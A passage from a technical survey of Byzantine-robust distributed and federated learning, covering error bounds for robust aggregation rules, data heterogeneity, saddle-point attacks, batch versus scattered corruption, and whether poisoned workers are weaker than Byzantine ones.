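How large is the honest spread? If all the workers draw their examples from one distribution, it shrinks as each worker gets more data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what this means for training with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Each worker holds m examples and sends the average gradient over all of them in every round. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of parameters, the final error is

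f/n · 1/√m + 1/√(nm).

When each worker averages m gradients, its average has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√m, and f Byzantine workers out of n can shift the combined result by a fraction f/n of that. The error also includes the sampling error that would remain if every worker were honest, which is proportional to 1/√(nm). With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per worker, both terms are 0.001, ignoring constants. The terms are equal when f = √n, so with fewer Byzantine workers than that, most of the error is sampling error.

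Both terms vanish as m grows, even if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. This depends on honest workers sending nearly identical gradients once they have enough data.

For strongly convex losses, the error is the distance to the best parameters. Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same dependence on f, n and m by considering the estimation of a Gaussian mean. For nonconvex losses, they proved that at least one of the models visited during training has a gradient whose norm is at most a constant times this error.

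The proof for the trimmed mean assumes that every coordinate of the gradient is sub-exponential, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare. It also requires the server to know an upper bound on f/n, which determines how many messages to trim. The median needs neither assumption, only that the gradients have bounded variance and are not too skewed, but its error has an extra term of 1/m, which matters only if m is smaller than n. The corruption term is proportional to f/n and not to √(f/n) because of these limits on rare, large gradients.

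Yin and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, among 40 workers and relabelled every digit y as 9 − y on 5% of the workers. The accuracy of a linear classifier was 88.0% without an attack. Under attack it was 76.8% with plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The corrupted workers were poisoned workers, since they computed correct gradients on false labels. The test therefore did not show what an attacker who sends arbitrary vectors could do.

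Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied workers that use one new example in each round. For a convex loss, their method gets within δ of the minimum after about

1/(nδ²) + (f/n)²/δ²

rounds, leaving out logarithms and a usually smaller term. After m rounds each worker has used m examples, and solving for δ gives the same two terms as above. Alistarh and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

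Their server keeps a running average of each worker's gradients. After k rounds, the random error in an honest worker's average is about 1/√k, so the server can expel a worker whose average strays much further than that from the others. This comparison over time lets each worker make just one pass through its data, whereas Yin's method requires a full pass in every round. It also avoids a factor of d in the number of examples needed because of sampling noise.

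This guarantee requires the stronger assumption that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one. Large neural networks do not obviously satisfy either this assumption or convexity.

### Nonconvex training on heterogeneous data

In federated learning, phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only their updates. Their data distributions differ, so the honest gradients differ too, however much data each worker has. The heterogeneity ζ² measures this difference.

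Suppose ζ² is a limit that holds at every θ, each worker sends its full gradient, and the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule for T rounds. Allouah and colleagues proved that the server can then pick a model θ̂ from those it has visited with

‖∇L(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4LΔ/T.

L(θ) is the honest loss, and the constants L and Δ have the same meaning as in the rate for ordinary SGD. The term 4LΔ/T is the usual error from starting far from a stationary point, and it shrinks toward zero with more rounds. The term 4κζ² does not depend on T, so more rounds do not reduce it. With a rule whose κ is of order f/n, this term is of order (f/n)ζ². No algorithm can avoid an error of this order, even if every corrupted worker computes its gradients correctly.

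The floor exists because, in each round, the aggregated gradient can be off by √κ·ζ in any direction. As long as the honest gradient is much longer than this error, the update still points roughly downhill. Once their lengths are similar, the Byzantine workers can cancel the honest gradient, and training stalls.

The limit on honest variance is essential because (f, κ)-robustness bounds the error only in proportion to the honest spread, so without that limit it gives no fixed bound. If ζ = 0, the honest workers all send the same vector, and the error floor is zero.

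With the trimmed mean and 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, κ is 0.84, and the theorem allows a final gradient of up to 1.8ζ. With one Byzantine worker out of 100, the bound is 0.5ζ. The theorem establishes how the floor scales, but with 10% Byzantine workers it allows a gradient longer than the typical difference between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean.

A fixed limit on ζ² also excludes very simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a case of least squares with two workers whose gradients at θ are θ and 0. Their mean squared distance from the common mean is θ²/4, which grows without limit. The paper therefore allows the honest spread to grow with the honest gradient:

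honest spread at θ ≤ ζ² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖².

The two workers satisfy this with ζ = 0 and B = 1. Under this condition, though, the limit on the Byzantine fraction drops from one half to

1/(2 + B²),

or one third for B = 1. To see how this can happen, suppose f workers have steep losses with a minimum at z, another f have equally steep losses with a minimum at 0, and the rest have almost flat losses around 0. Either steep group could be the Byzantine one. The honest loss is lowest near z in one case and at 0 in the other, and the flat losses are too weak to make up the difference. The larger B is, the more the honest slopes may differ.

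The nonconvex floor becomes κζ²/(1 − κB²), which requires κB² < 1. If κB² reached 1, the aggregation error could be as large as the honest gradient, and training could stall anywhere.

Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest workers images of a single MNIST digit, while up to nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four aggregation rules they tested failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A threshold of 1/(2 + B²) can explain why the rules failed before the Byzantine fraction reached one half.

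Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the theory to workers that compute gradients on small batches. Gradient noise then adds a second floor, and the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

(Δ + σ²)/√T + κζ² + κσ²,

divided by 1 − κB². The noise floor κσ² disappears if each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. The heterogeneity floor κζ² remains.

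Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds. Their proof uses an aggregation rule whose error is always as large as its κ allows and in a harmful direction. It shows that an analysis based only on κ cannot give a better bound, though a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may still do better.

Robust aggregation can do worse than plain averaging on heterogeneous data even if nobody attacks. If six of ten honest workers send 0 in some coordinate and four send 1, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0, so the four have no effect on the update in that coordinate. Ruan and colleagues found that, without attackers, the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging on strongly heterogeneous data, with or without momentum.

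*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (November 2026) proves convergence on heterogeneous nonconvex problems for Muon, a newer optimiser that orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix. It too assumes a limit on how much the honest workers' gradients differ.

### False minima near saddle points

A small honest gradient does not rule out a saddle point, and Byzantine workers can exploit this because a small error is enough to reverse the gradient there. Suppose the loss along one direction is −½x², whose gradient is −x, and the honest messages have the same spread as in the worked example. The attackers can shift the trimmed mean by up to 0.083. When x is within 0.083 of the saddle point, they can therefore make the server move back towards it, so that the saddle point behaves like a local minimum.

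*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) identified the saddle point attack and gave a method for identically distributed data that ends near a second-order stationary point. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) also finds approximate local minima, by using workers' behaviour over many rounds. With fewer than √n Byzantine workers, the number of examples it needs matches the best known result for training without attackers. The two terms in Yin's error are equal at this same threshold.

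### How the rules fare on heterogeneous data

The median and Krum have coefficients that don't shrink with f/n. *Fixing by Mixing* repairs this with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces every message with the average of its n − f nearest messages, including itself, before applying the rule. In the earlier example with 50 honest workers at −1, 50 at 1 and a Byzantine worker at 1, mixing turns every 1 into 0.02 and every −1 into 0. The median is then 0.02 instead of 1.

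Applying mixing to a rule with coefficient κ gives a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f)·(κ + 1). This bound has the best possible order, f/n, but its constant is large. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that the bound is below κ only if the Byzantine fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. Mixing also takes more computation and can lower the share of Byzantine workers that a rule tolerates.

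In tests, mixing has helped beyond that range. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST using 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, with the digits spread very unevenly across workers. Without attackers, the accuracy was 98%. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, next to the coefficients from their formulas for this setting.

| Rule | Proven κ without mixing | Worst accuracy without mixing | Worst accuracy with mixing |
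|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Median | 8.3 | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Krum | 8.7 | 10.2% | 70.1% |

With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, mixing makes the proven coefficient worse for all four rules, yet it raised the worst accuracy of each. The median and the geometric median have the same proven coefficient, but their accuracies without mixing were very different. The coefficient describes the worst possible messages, and real gradients under a particular attack can be quite different. The coefficient is therefore a poor guide for choosing between rules whose κ is of the same order.

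*SoK* (2025), a more recent benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, supports this. It compared many rules on CIFAR10. On identically distributed data, averaged over its data-poisoning attacks, the trimmed mean reached 66.1% accuracy and plain averaging reached 65.9%. The median reached 75.1%, although its proven κ is worse than the trimmed mean's.

Heterogeneity in the workers' data matters more than the choice of rule. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested defences on CIFAR-10 with 3 malicious workers out of 10. On identically distributed data, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum all kept a worst-case accuracy of about 80%. On heterogeneous data, accuracy fell and momentum no longer helped consistently. Colluding attackers were particularly effective when their messages stayed close to the honest ones. ProDiGy's own rule, which scores workers by how near and how suspiciously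 similar their messages are, performed better than the others.

Such results may still overstate how well the defences work. The best-known attacks set their deviation from the honest mean according to the spread among honest workers, and they were designed for identically distributed data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrated two of them for the larger spread of heterogeneous data. Both became significantly more effective, often surpassing attacks designed for heterogeneous data. A companion abstract warns that current defences may create a false sense of security. Accuracy measured against the older versions is therefore only an upper limit on what a defence would achieve against a careful attacker.

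## Is a corrupted worker worse than the same number of corrupted examples spread over all workers?

Suppose 100 workers hold 1,000 examples each, and an attacker corrupts 10% of the 100,000 examples. The attacker could corrupt every example on ten workers or 100 examples on every worker. The scattered examples do far more harm if all the honest data come from one distribution, but the ten corrupted workers do more harm if the honest workers' data differ enough.

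### Batches from one distribution

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced the case in which the attacker corrupts whole datasets. They imagine a keyboard app that learns from millions of phones which word people meant by a given typo. Each phone supplies too few examples to learn from alone, and some phones may belong to people trying to sabotage the suggestions. The task is to estimate the probability of every possible outcome, and the error is the ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute errors in these probabilities.

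If the attacker writes f of the n batches and each batch holds m examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

f/n · 1/√(2m),

even with infinitely many batches. For 10% corruption and m = 1,000, this floor is about 0.002. When the attacker can corrupt single examples anywhere, the floor is the corrupted share itself, 0.1 in this case, as Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, show with a two-outcome example. Larger batches do not lower it.

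Coin flips show where the gap comes from. Let every example be a flip of the same coin, whose chance of heads we want to estimate. Suppose first that the attacker controls 100 of the 1,000 flips on every worker. If the coin is fair, the attacker sets all its flips to heads, and the share of heads becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the attacker sets 90 of its 100 flips on each worker to tails, and the share is also 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. Every worker reports about 550 heads in both cases and no worker stands out, so any estimate is at least five percentage points off in one of the cases.

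Now suppose that the attacker controls ten whole workers. The honest totals for a fair coin lie around 500 with a standard deviation of 16, so a worker that reports 1,000 heads is easy to spot. Ten workers that report 540 heads each are harder to spot, but they move the overall share by only 0.4 points. An attacker with 10% of the batches can at best make a fair coin look like one that lands heads about 50.4% of the time, because the distributions of the total from 1,000 flips of these two coins are about 0.1 apart in total variation distance. Any estimate is then at least 0.2 points off for one of the two coins, which is a twenty-fifth of the error from scattered flips.

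Qiao and Valiant's algorithm matches their lower bound up to a constant, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, and their proof covers only corrupted shares below 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm runs in polynomial time and tolerates up to 40% corrupted batches in theory. Like the coin example, it relies on the fact that, for any set of outcomes, the share of a clean batch that falls in the set lies within a few multiples of 1/√m of the true probability. The algorithm looks for a set on which many batches lie far from the median batch, and gives each such batch a score equal to its squared distance from the median. It then deletes batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is small. Each batch it deletes is corrupted with probability at least 95%. Corrupted batches close to the median remain, but they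 can move the average by only about f/n · 1/√m.

Their proven error is

100 · f/n · √(log(n/f)/m),

which is about 0.5 in the running example, worse than the error from ignoring the batches altogether. The constant comes from a loose proof. In simulations with up to 49% corrupted batches, the algorithm estimated the distribution nearly as well as an oracle that knew which batches were bad.

The logarithmic factor may be unavoidable for fast algorithms. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, reach the same rate with a different method and prove that algorithms that use the data only through averages cannot improve on it with polynomial resources. The factor is small, about 1.5 when 10% of batches are corrupted and 2.6 when 0.1% are.

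### Averages of gradients

Training needs averages of vectors more than it needs probabilities. Here the comparison follows from the σ√ε floor for contaminated examples. When all the honest data come from one distribution, a worker's average of m gradients has a standard deviation of σ/√m in each direction, so a server that runs a robust mean estimator on these averages gets an error of order

σ√(f/(nm)).

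When the corrupted examples are scattered over all workers, the error is of order σ√ε. At the same share of corrupted data, this is √m times the error with corrupted workers, where m is the number of examples per worker, or about 32 times for m = 1,000.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of corruption. The attacker writes the whole datasets of some workers and replaces a fraction α of the examples on each of the others. Treating everything as scattered corruption would give an error of order σ√(f/n + α). The paper's polynomial-time algorithm has error of order σ√α, so the wholly corrupted workers do not increase the order of the error. This is because α is at least 1/m once every worker has a bad example, so √α is at least √(f/(nm)).

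That inequality has an odd consequence. With 1,000 examples per worker, their bound for one bad example on each worker is about 0.03σ, ignoring constants. The bound for ten wholly corrupted workers out of 100 is about 0.01σ, although the attacker has corrupted a hundred times as many examples in that case.

How much batches help also depends on how often the clean data contain extreme values. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, derived the best possible rates for estimating a single number. The table applies them to 10% corruption with 1,000 examples per worker. It leaves out constants, logarithms and ordinary sampling error, and assumes the spread of the clean data is at most 1.

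| What the analyst can assume about clean data | Error when 10% of workers are wholly corrupted | Error when 10% of examples are corrupted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Bounded fourth moment | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Bounded variance only | 0.01 | 0.32 |

With scattered corruption, the error rises as the assumption about the tails gets weaker. With corrupted workers, the error stays the same as long as the fourth moment is bounded, because averages of 1,000 examples are then close to Gaussian. Ng and colleagues show that this holds when the corrupted share of workers is above roughly 1/m. Below that share, the error also depends on the tails of the clean data.

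### Learning a model from many sources

The same advantage appears when the goal is a model with low loss. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, give the learner n datasets of m examples, which they call sources, and let an attacker rewrite f of them. The learner must find a model whose expected loss is close to the lowest in its class. If the attacker can corrupt single examples anywhere, Kearns and Li's floor rules out getting arbitrarily close, even with unlimited data. If it can corrupt only whole sources, and fewer than half of them, Konstantinov and colleagues proved that the excess loss goes to zero as m grows. For many common classes of model, and an attacker that must pick its sources before seeing the data, the excess loss is of order

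1/√((n − f)m) + f/n · 1/√m.

These are essentially the two terms that Yin and colleagues found for the trimmed mean. Konstantinov and colleagues did not assume convexity or smoothness. They assumed only that, on a large enough sample, the average losses of all models in the class are simultaneously close to their expected losses.

Their learner filters the sources before training:

1. For each pair of sources, find the model on which the two datasets' average losses differ most. That difference is the distance between the two sources.
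2. Trust a source if it lies within a set threshold of at least half of the other sources.
3. Pool the trusted sources and train on them as usual.

Honest sources lie within about 1/√m of one another, so with a suitable threshold they all pass. Since fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, a corrupted source can pass only if it lies close to at least one honest source. Every model's average loss on it is then within about 1/√m of the true loss. Corrupted sources make up at most a fraction f/n of the sources, so together they can distort the pooled loss by at most about f/(n√m), which is the second term. The learner doesn't need to know f.

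The filter is hard to use on a large network because step 1 requires a search through all possible models for every pair of sources. Konstantinov and colleagues do not address the computing time. The constants in their bound are also large. For 100 sources of 1,000 examples each, with ten sources corrupted, the bound at 95% confidence allows an excess loss of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, not counting the term for the complexity of the model class. Without the constants, the rate would give less than 0.01.

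Jain and Orlitsky proved a similar result for classification in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020), with an error of order f/n · √(log(n/f)/m). They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for one simple class of models, which label a set of intervals on a line.

### Merging the sources

Many training pipelines pool all the data first and then apply some robust procedure to the pool. Konstantinov and colleagues' second theorem shows that this throws the advantage away. For any learner that merges the sources, there are a distribution and an attacker for which the expected loss exceeds

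(f/n) / (8(1 − f/n))

with probability above 1/20, even though some model in the class makes no errors. The bound is 1.4% for ten corrupted sources out of 100, and neither n nor m appears in it except through the corrupted share.

To see why, suppose an input u makes up one ninth of the clean data and the learner does not know its label. In 90 honest sources of 1,000 examples each, u appears about 10,000 times with the right label. The attacker fills its ten sources with 10,000 copies of u, all with the wrong label. If the sources are pooled, the two labels are equally common, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of 11%. If the sources stay separate, u has one label in 90 of them and the other label in ten, so the learner can follow the majority.

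The same sources are corrupted in both cases of this example, so the attacker is no stronger. The learner has discarded the information about which source each example came from.

Shuffling the data before dividing them among workers has the same effect. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) shows that if the data are split into large enough random subsets, each contains at most slightly more than its proportional share of bad examples. After a shuffle, the ten corrupted sources above become 100 bad examples on each worker, give or take ten. A server that then applies robust aggregation to the workers' gradients faces the scattered attack, even though the attacker supplied ten whole sources. A trainer who knows where the data came from does better to filter by source before shuffling.

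### More sources or larger sources?

Keeping the sources separate does not bring the error to zero if each source is small. Suppose u makes up only one in 9,000 clean examples. An honest source of 1,000 examples then has about a one in nine chance of containing u, so about ten of the 90 honest sources contain it, usually once. The attacker puts one copy with the wrong label into each of its ten sources, so the learner sees each label in about ten sources. If it guesses wrong, its error is one in 9,000.

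Multiplying the number of sources by a hundred would give about 1,000 votes for each label, and the learner would still have to guess. Giving each source more examples would let more honest sources see u, which would break the tie. Konstantinov and colleagues proved the general form of this limit. Whatever the learner does, there are cases in which its expected loss exceeds

(f/n) / (8m)

with probability above 1/20, however many sources there are. For ten corrupted sources out of 100 with 1,000 examples each, that is about 0.001%. The limit falls in proportion to m and does not depend on n, as long as the corrupted share stays fixed.

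Ng and colleagues found that when batches differ in size, the best group of batches of similar size alone determines the achievable error, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose 100 million phones hold ten examples each and 1,000 hospitals hold 10,000 examples each, and each source has a 1% chance of being corrupted. For Gaussian data with σ = 1, the error from corruption is about 0.01/√10 = 0.003 if we use only the phones and 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001 if we use only the hospitals. The hospitals' sampling error is larger, about 0.0003. Even so, using only the hospitals gives a total error about ten times smaller than using only the phones, despite discarding 99% of the data.

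Honest participants can still gain from joining a group that contains attackers. Training alone on 1,000 examples gives an excess loss of order 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. In the group of 100 sources with ten corrupted ones, the excess loss is of order 0.007. Both figures ignore constants, and the comparison assumes all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution.

### When the workers' data differ

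Qiao and Valiant allowed each honest batch to come from its own distribution, within ℓ₁ distance ω of the target. This raises the error floor by 2ω, and neither larger batches nor fewer corrupted ones remove that term. All the honest batches could deviate from the target in the same direction, and the learner couldn't detect it.

Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid this by taking the average honest loss as the target, whatever distributions the data come from. For their model with f fully poisoned workers and b bad examples out of m on every other worker, they published a result in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It gives the lowest excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor:

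Θ( (f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ ).

The symbol Θ means that the upper and lower bounds have the same order. The constant μ measures curvature through the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss. A nonconvex loss can satisfy this condition, but only if every stationary point is a global minimum. Most neural network losses are not known to satisfy it.

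Each term is a squared gradient error divided by μ, which converts the error into a loss under the curvature condition. Within one worker, b bad examples out of m can shift a robust average by about σ√(b/m), the same floor as for contaminated examples. Across workers, f bad workers out of n can shift a robust average by about ζ√(f/n).

Their algorithm removes outliers twice. Each worker first applies a trimmed mean to the gradients of its own examples, and the server then applies robust aggregation to the workers' messages. A worker with a few bad examples can therefore still contribute useful gradients, which it could not do if the server had to accept or reject its whole message.

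If the attacker corrupts the same share ε either way, the floor is εζ²/μ for whole workers and εσ²/μ for scattered examples. Corrupting whole workers is therefore worse when ζ exceeds σ, that is, when honest workers' averages differ from one another more than the examples within a worker do.

Sampling alone makes ζ small. If all the workers draw their data from the same distribution, their average gradients still differ by chance, with a variance of σ²/m. Putting ζ² ≈ σ²/m into the first term gives

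(f/n) · σ²/(mμ),

which is m times smaller than the floor for the same share of scattered examples. The corresponding gradient error is σ√(f/(nm)), the rate for untrusted batches. So the batch result is the special case in which the only differences between honest workers come from sampling.

Suppose we divide a fixed pool of clean examples equally among the workers. At any θ, the variance of the gradients over the whole pool equals σ² + ζ², the variance within workers plus the variance between them. Moving examples between workers can therefore raise one variance only by lowering the other.

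For example, let half of the clean examples equal 1 and half equal −1, with the loss ½(θ − x)², for which μ = 1. If we sort the data so that each worker holds only one of the two values, then σ² = 0 and ζ² = 1. If we shuffle them, then σ² ≈ 1 and ζ² ≈ 1/1,000. The table gives the excess loss that an attacker with 10% of the data can force in each case, ignoring sampling error.

| Clean data | Attacker writes 10 of 100 workers | Attacker writes 100 of 1,000 examples on every worker |
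|---|---|---|
| Sorted by value | 0.006 | 0 |
| Shuffled | 0.00001 | 0.006 |

When the data are sorted, each worker can find its true value by taking the majority of its own examples, so the scattered attack has no effect. But the server cannot tell ten corrupted workers that send only 1s from ten honest workers that hold only 1s. Shuffling the data makes the scattered attack the more harmful one, because the attacker's 1s look the same as honest 1s within each worker, while a worker that sends only 1s is an obvious outlier.

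Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula gives a floor of order 0.1, while the table has 0.006, because the formula has to cover every dataset with the same variances, including those with rare extreme values. The formula and the table rank the two attacks in the same order.

### One bad example in a mini-batch

In large training runs, workers usually compute gradients on small random batches instead of their whole datasets. A simple way to apply Byzantine theory to scattered corruption is to count a worker as Byzantine in a given round if its batch contains any bad example. With a fraction ε of bad examples and B examples in a batch, a batch escapes with probability (1 − ε)^B, so the expected share of workers that count as Byzantine is

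1 − (1 − ε)^B.

| Share of bad examples | B = 32 | B = 256 | B = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |

If 0.1% of examples are bad and each worker draws a batch of 1,024, about 64% of the workers have at least one bad example. If all of these workers count as Byzantine, a theorem that assumes f < n/2 no longer applies. The expected share of workers with a bad example reaches one half when the batch size B is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the fraction of bad examples. This is 693 examples for ε = 0.1% and 69 for ε = 1%.

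This conflicts with the usual advice for dealing with Byzantine workers. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) found, in theory and in experiments, that the best batch size per worker grows with the Byzantine fraction. Larger batches make the honest gradients more alike, so malicious ones are easier to detect. But when the corruption is in the examples, larger batches also make more workers count as Byzantine. A trainer who estimates f from the formula above, raises B to match and then estimates f again would end up counting most workers as Byzantine.

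The count treats a batch with one bad example as if the attacker had written the whole message. That is accurate only if a single example can produce any gradient the attacker chooses, as in linear regression with no bounds on the inputs and labels.

This changes if each worker clips, shortening every example's gradient to a length of at most C before averaging. Replacing one example then moves the average of 1,024 gradients by at most 2C/1,024, or about 0.002C. If the noise in a single gradient is about as large as C, the batch average already varies by about C/√1,024 = 0.03C between honest workers, roughly sixteen times as much. A batch with any bad examples has only 1.6 of them on average. Its worker therefore behaves like an honest worker with slightly different data, and adds a little to ζ².

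Ng and colleagues use the same technique in their estimator. Each worker truncates its examples to the range from −T to T before averaging, so one example can move a worker's average by at most 2T/m. They do this to limit the random noise that privacy requires, but it also limits how far a poisoner can move the average with each example.

Clipping limits the length of the gradients, so plain averaging over all the workers is enough for a guarantee. The average moves by at most 2εC, or 0.002C in the example, however the attacker distributes the bad examples. The formula that counts 64% of the workers as Byzantine would give no bound.

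If a worker averages its gradients before clipping, instead of clipping each example's gradient separately, one enormous gradient can still determine the direction of its message. About 64 workers out of 100 could then send vectors of length C in the attacker's chosen direction, which would move the average by about 0.64C.

Clipping each example also has drawbacks, since the worker has to compute the examples' gradients separately and any honest gradient longer than C gets distorted. To leave most honest gradients intact, C has to be about the length of a typical one, which was 100σ for the 10,000 parameters in the Sever example. With ε = 0.1%, the bound 2εC is then 0.2σ, about six times the floor of 0.03σ that the best estimators reach, up to a constant.

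## Does it help that a poisoned worker must compute its gradients honestly?

Robust aggregation protects against workers that can send any vector in any round, but many researchers find such attackers unrealistic. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a well-secured email system in a government or university. Users who want to spoil its spam filter cannot change the software that computes the gradients, but they can mark spam as legitimate mail. This makes them poisoned workers, because the software correctly computes the gradient of the loss on their false labels.

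Any guarantee against Byzantine workers also holds against poisoned ones. The objection is that such a guarantee may be weaker than necessary, and that defending against messages that poisoned workers can't send may reduce accuracy. If so, we should be able to prove a lower error for poisoned workers. The results below concern the loss on the honest workers' own data. Boudou and colleagues showed that Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned ones on new data.

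Poisoning does have the advantage of being harder to catch, as Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out in 2022, because a poisoner can hand over its whole dataset and show that it did exactly the computation the server asked for. In content moderation, where people disagree about the right answer, it can also claim that the labels are its sincere opinion.

### From an arbitrary message to a dataset

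Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in one kind of training a poisoned worker can steer the model wherever a Byzantine one can. The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each worker i keeps a local model wᵢ and the server keeps a shared model θ. Training minimises

ℓ₁(w₁) + … + ℓₙ(wₙ) + λ‖θ − w₁‖² + … + λ‖θ − wₙ‖².

Here ℓᵢ is the total loss on worker i's examples, and the penalty, with strength λ, pulls the local models wᵢ and the shared model θ together. As λ grows, the setting approaches ordinary federated learning with a single model. In every round, worker i updates its local model and reports 2λ(θ − wᵢ), the gradient of its penalty with respect to θ. The server sums these gradients and takes a step, without any robust aggregation.

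Suppose nine honest workers have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and a tenth worker wants the shared model to end up at 1. The proof turns an attack with messages into an attack with data in two steps:

1. At θ = 1, the nine honest workers report 2λ each, or 18λ in total. A Byzantine worker can hold the shared model there by sending −18λ. A worker whose local model is 10 would send the same message honestly, since 2λ(1 − 10) = −18λ. The attacker can therefore replace its false messages with a false local model.
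2. The attacker now needs data from which training learns the local model 10. If it supplies enough examples with the labels that this model would give, its local model settles close to 10. The shared model then settles close to the average of the ten local models, which is 1.

In ordinary training, an example stops changing the model once the model fits it. Here, the penalty keeps pulling the shared model towards the local model even after the local model fits the poisoned examples.

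The general theorem is that, for any target model, a Byzantine worker can bring the shared model to the target with messages that converge if and only if, for any tolerance, there is a dataset with which a poisoned worker brings it within that tolerance. The first step needs convex losses and a constant step size. It also needs the attacker's messages to converge, because a fixed dataset cannot imitate messages that keep changing. The second step needs a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, which means that a worker who supplies enough examples consistent with some model must end up with a local model close to it, whatever the other workers supply. They proved that linear and logistic regression have this property.

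The theorem does not specify how many examples the attacker needs. For linear regression with the squared penalty, one example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to n and its label in proportion to n², so a simple check for outliers could catch it. Examples of ordinary size can have the same effect, but the attacker then needs on the order of n² of them, or 10,000 for 100 workers, ignoring constants.

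Farhadkhani and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier of MNIST digits. Ten honest workers held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 read as 0. With 2,000 poisoned images, 3.3% as many as the 60,000 honest ones, the shared model learned the false labelling completely. Some of the poisoned images had pixel values that no real image can have. A version restricted to valid pixel values worked equally well but needed considerably more data.

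How far an attacker can move the shared model depends heavily on the penalty. With the squared penalty, a worker's message grows with the distance between its local model and the shared one, so a distant local model can pull as hard as the attacker likes. If the penalty is λ‖θ − wᵢ‖, without the square, no worker's message can be longer than λ. The theorem also covers this penalty, but the two attackers it equates are then both weaker. In the MNIST experiment, a worker sending false gradients took over the shared model under the squared penalty but not under the unsquared one.

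The theorem does not cover deep networks. Their losses are not convex, and the second step requires the attacker's data to determine a single set of parameters. No data can do this for a deep network, because swapping two of its neurons changes the parameters but not the outputs. The theory does apply if every layer except the last is fixed in advance, since training the last layer is then linear regression or linear classification. The attacker must still find inputs that the fixed layers map to particular vectors.

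### The same floor for poisoned and Byzantine workers

A server that simply adds up the reports has no defence, so the equivalence leaves open whether a good defence could exploit the fact that a poisoned worker computes its gradients honestly. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied this question in 2024 for ordinary training of one shared model. Their lower bound of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ for fully corrupted workers also holds when the attacker can only poison data.

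The proof compares two runs of training that look the same to the server. In a one-parameter version, suppose 100 workers train with the loss ½(θ − x)², for which μ = 1. Ninety hold only the value 0, and ten hold only the value 3.18.

In the first run, the ten workers with 3.18 are poisoned. All the honest data equal 0, so the best model is θ = 0.

In the second run, ten of the workers with 0 are poisoned. The honest workers are the other 80 with 0 and the ten with 3.18, so the best model is the mean of their values, 0.35. Their heterogeneity ζ² is 1.

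Every worker holds the same data in both runs and sends the same gradients at every θ, so the server ends up with the same model. Whatever that model is, it lies at least 0.177 from the best one in one of the runs, which means an excess loss of at least ½ · 0.177² = 0.016. For general values and the loss ½μ(θ − x)², the same calculation gives

f/(n − 2f) · ζ²/(8μ),

which is of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ as long as f is well below n/2.

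Checking the workers' computation would not help, because every message in both runs is a correct gradient. In the second run, the poisoned workers hold exactly the data that 80 honest workers hold. The attack succeeds because honest workers may hold unusual data, and the more their data differ, the further apart the best models for the two runs can be.

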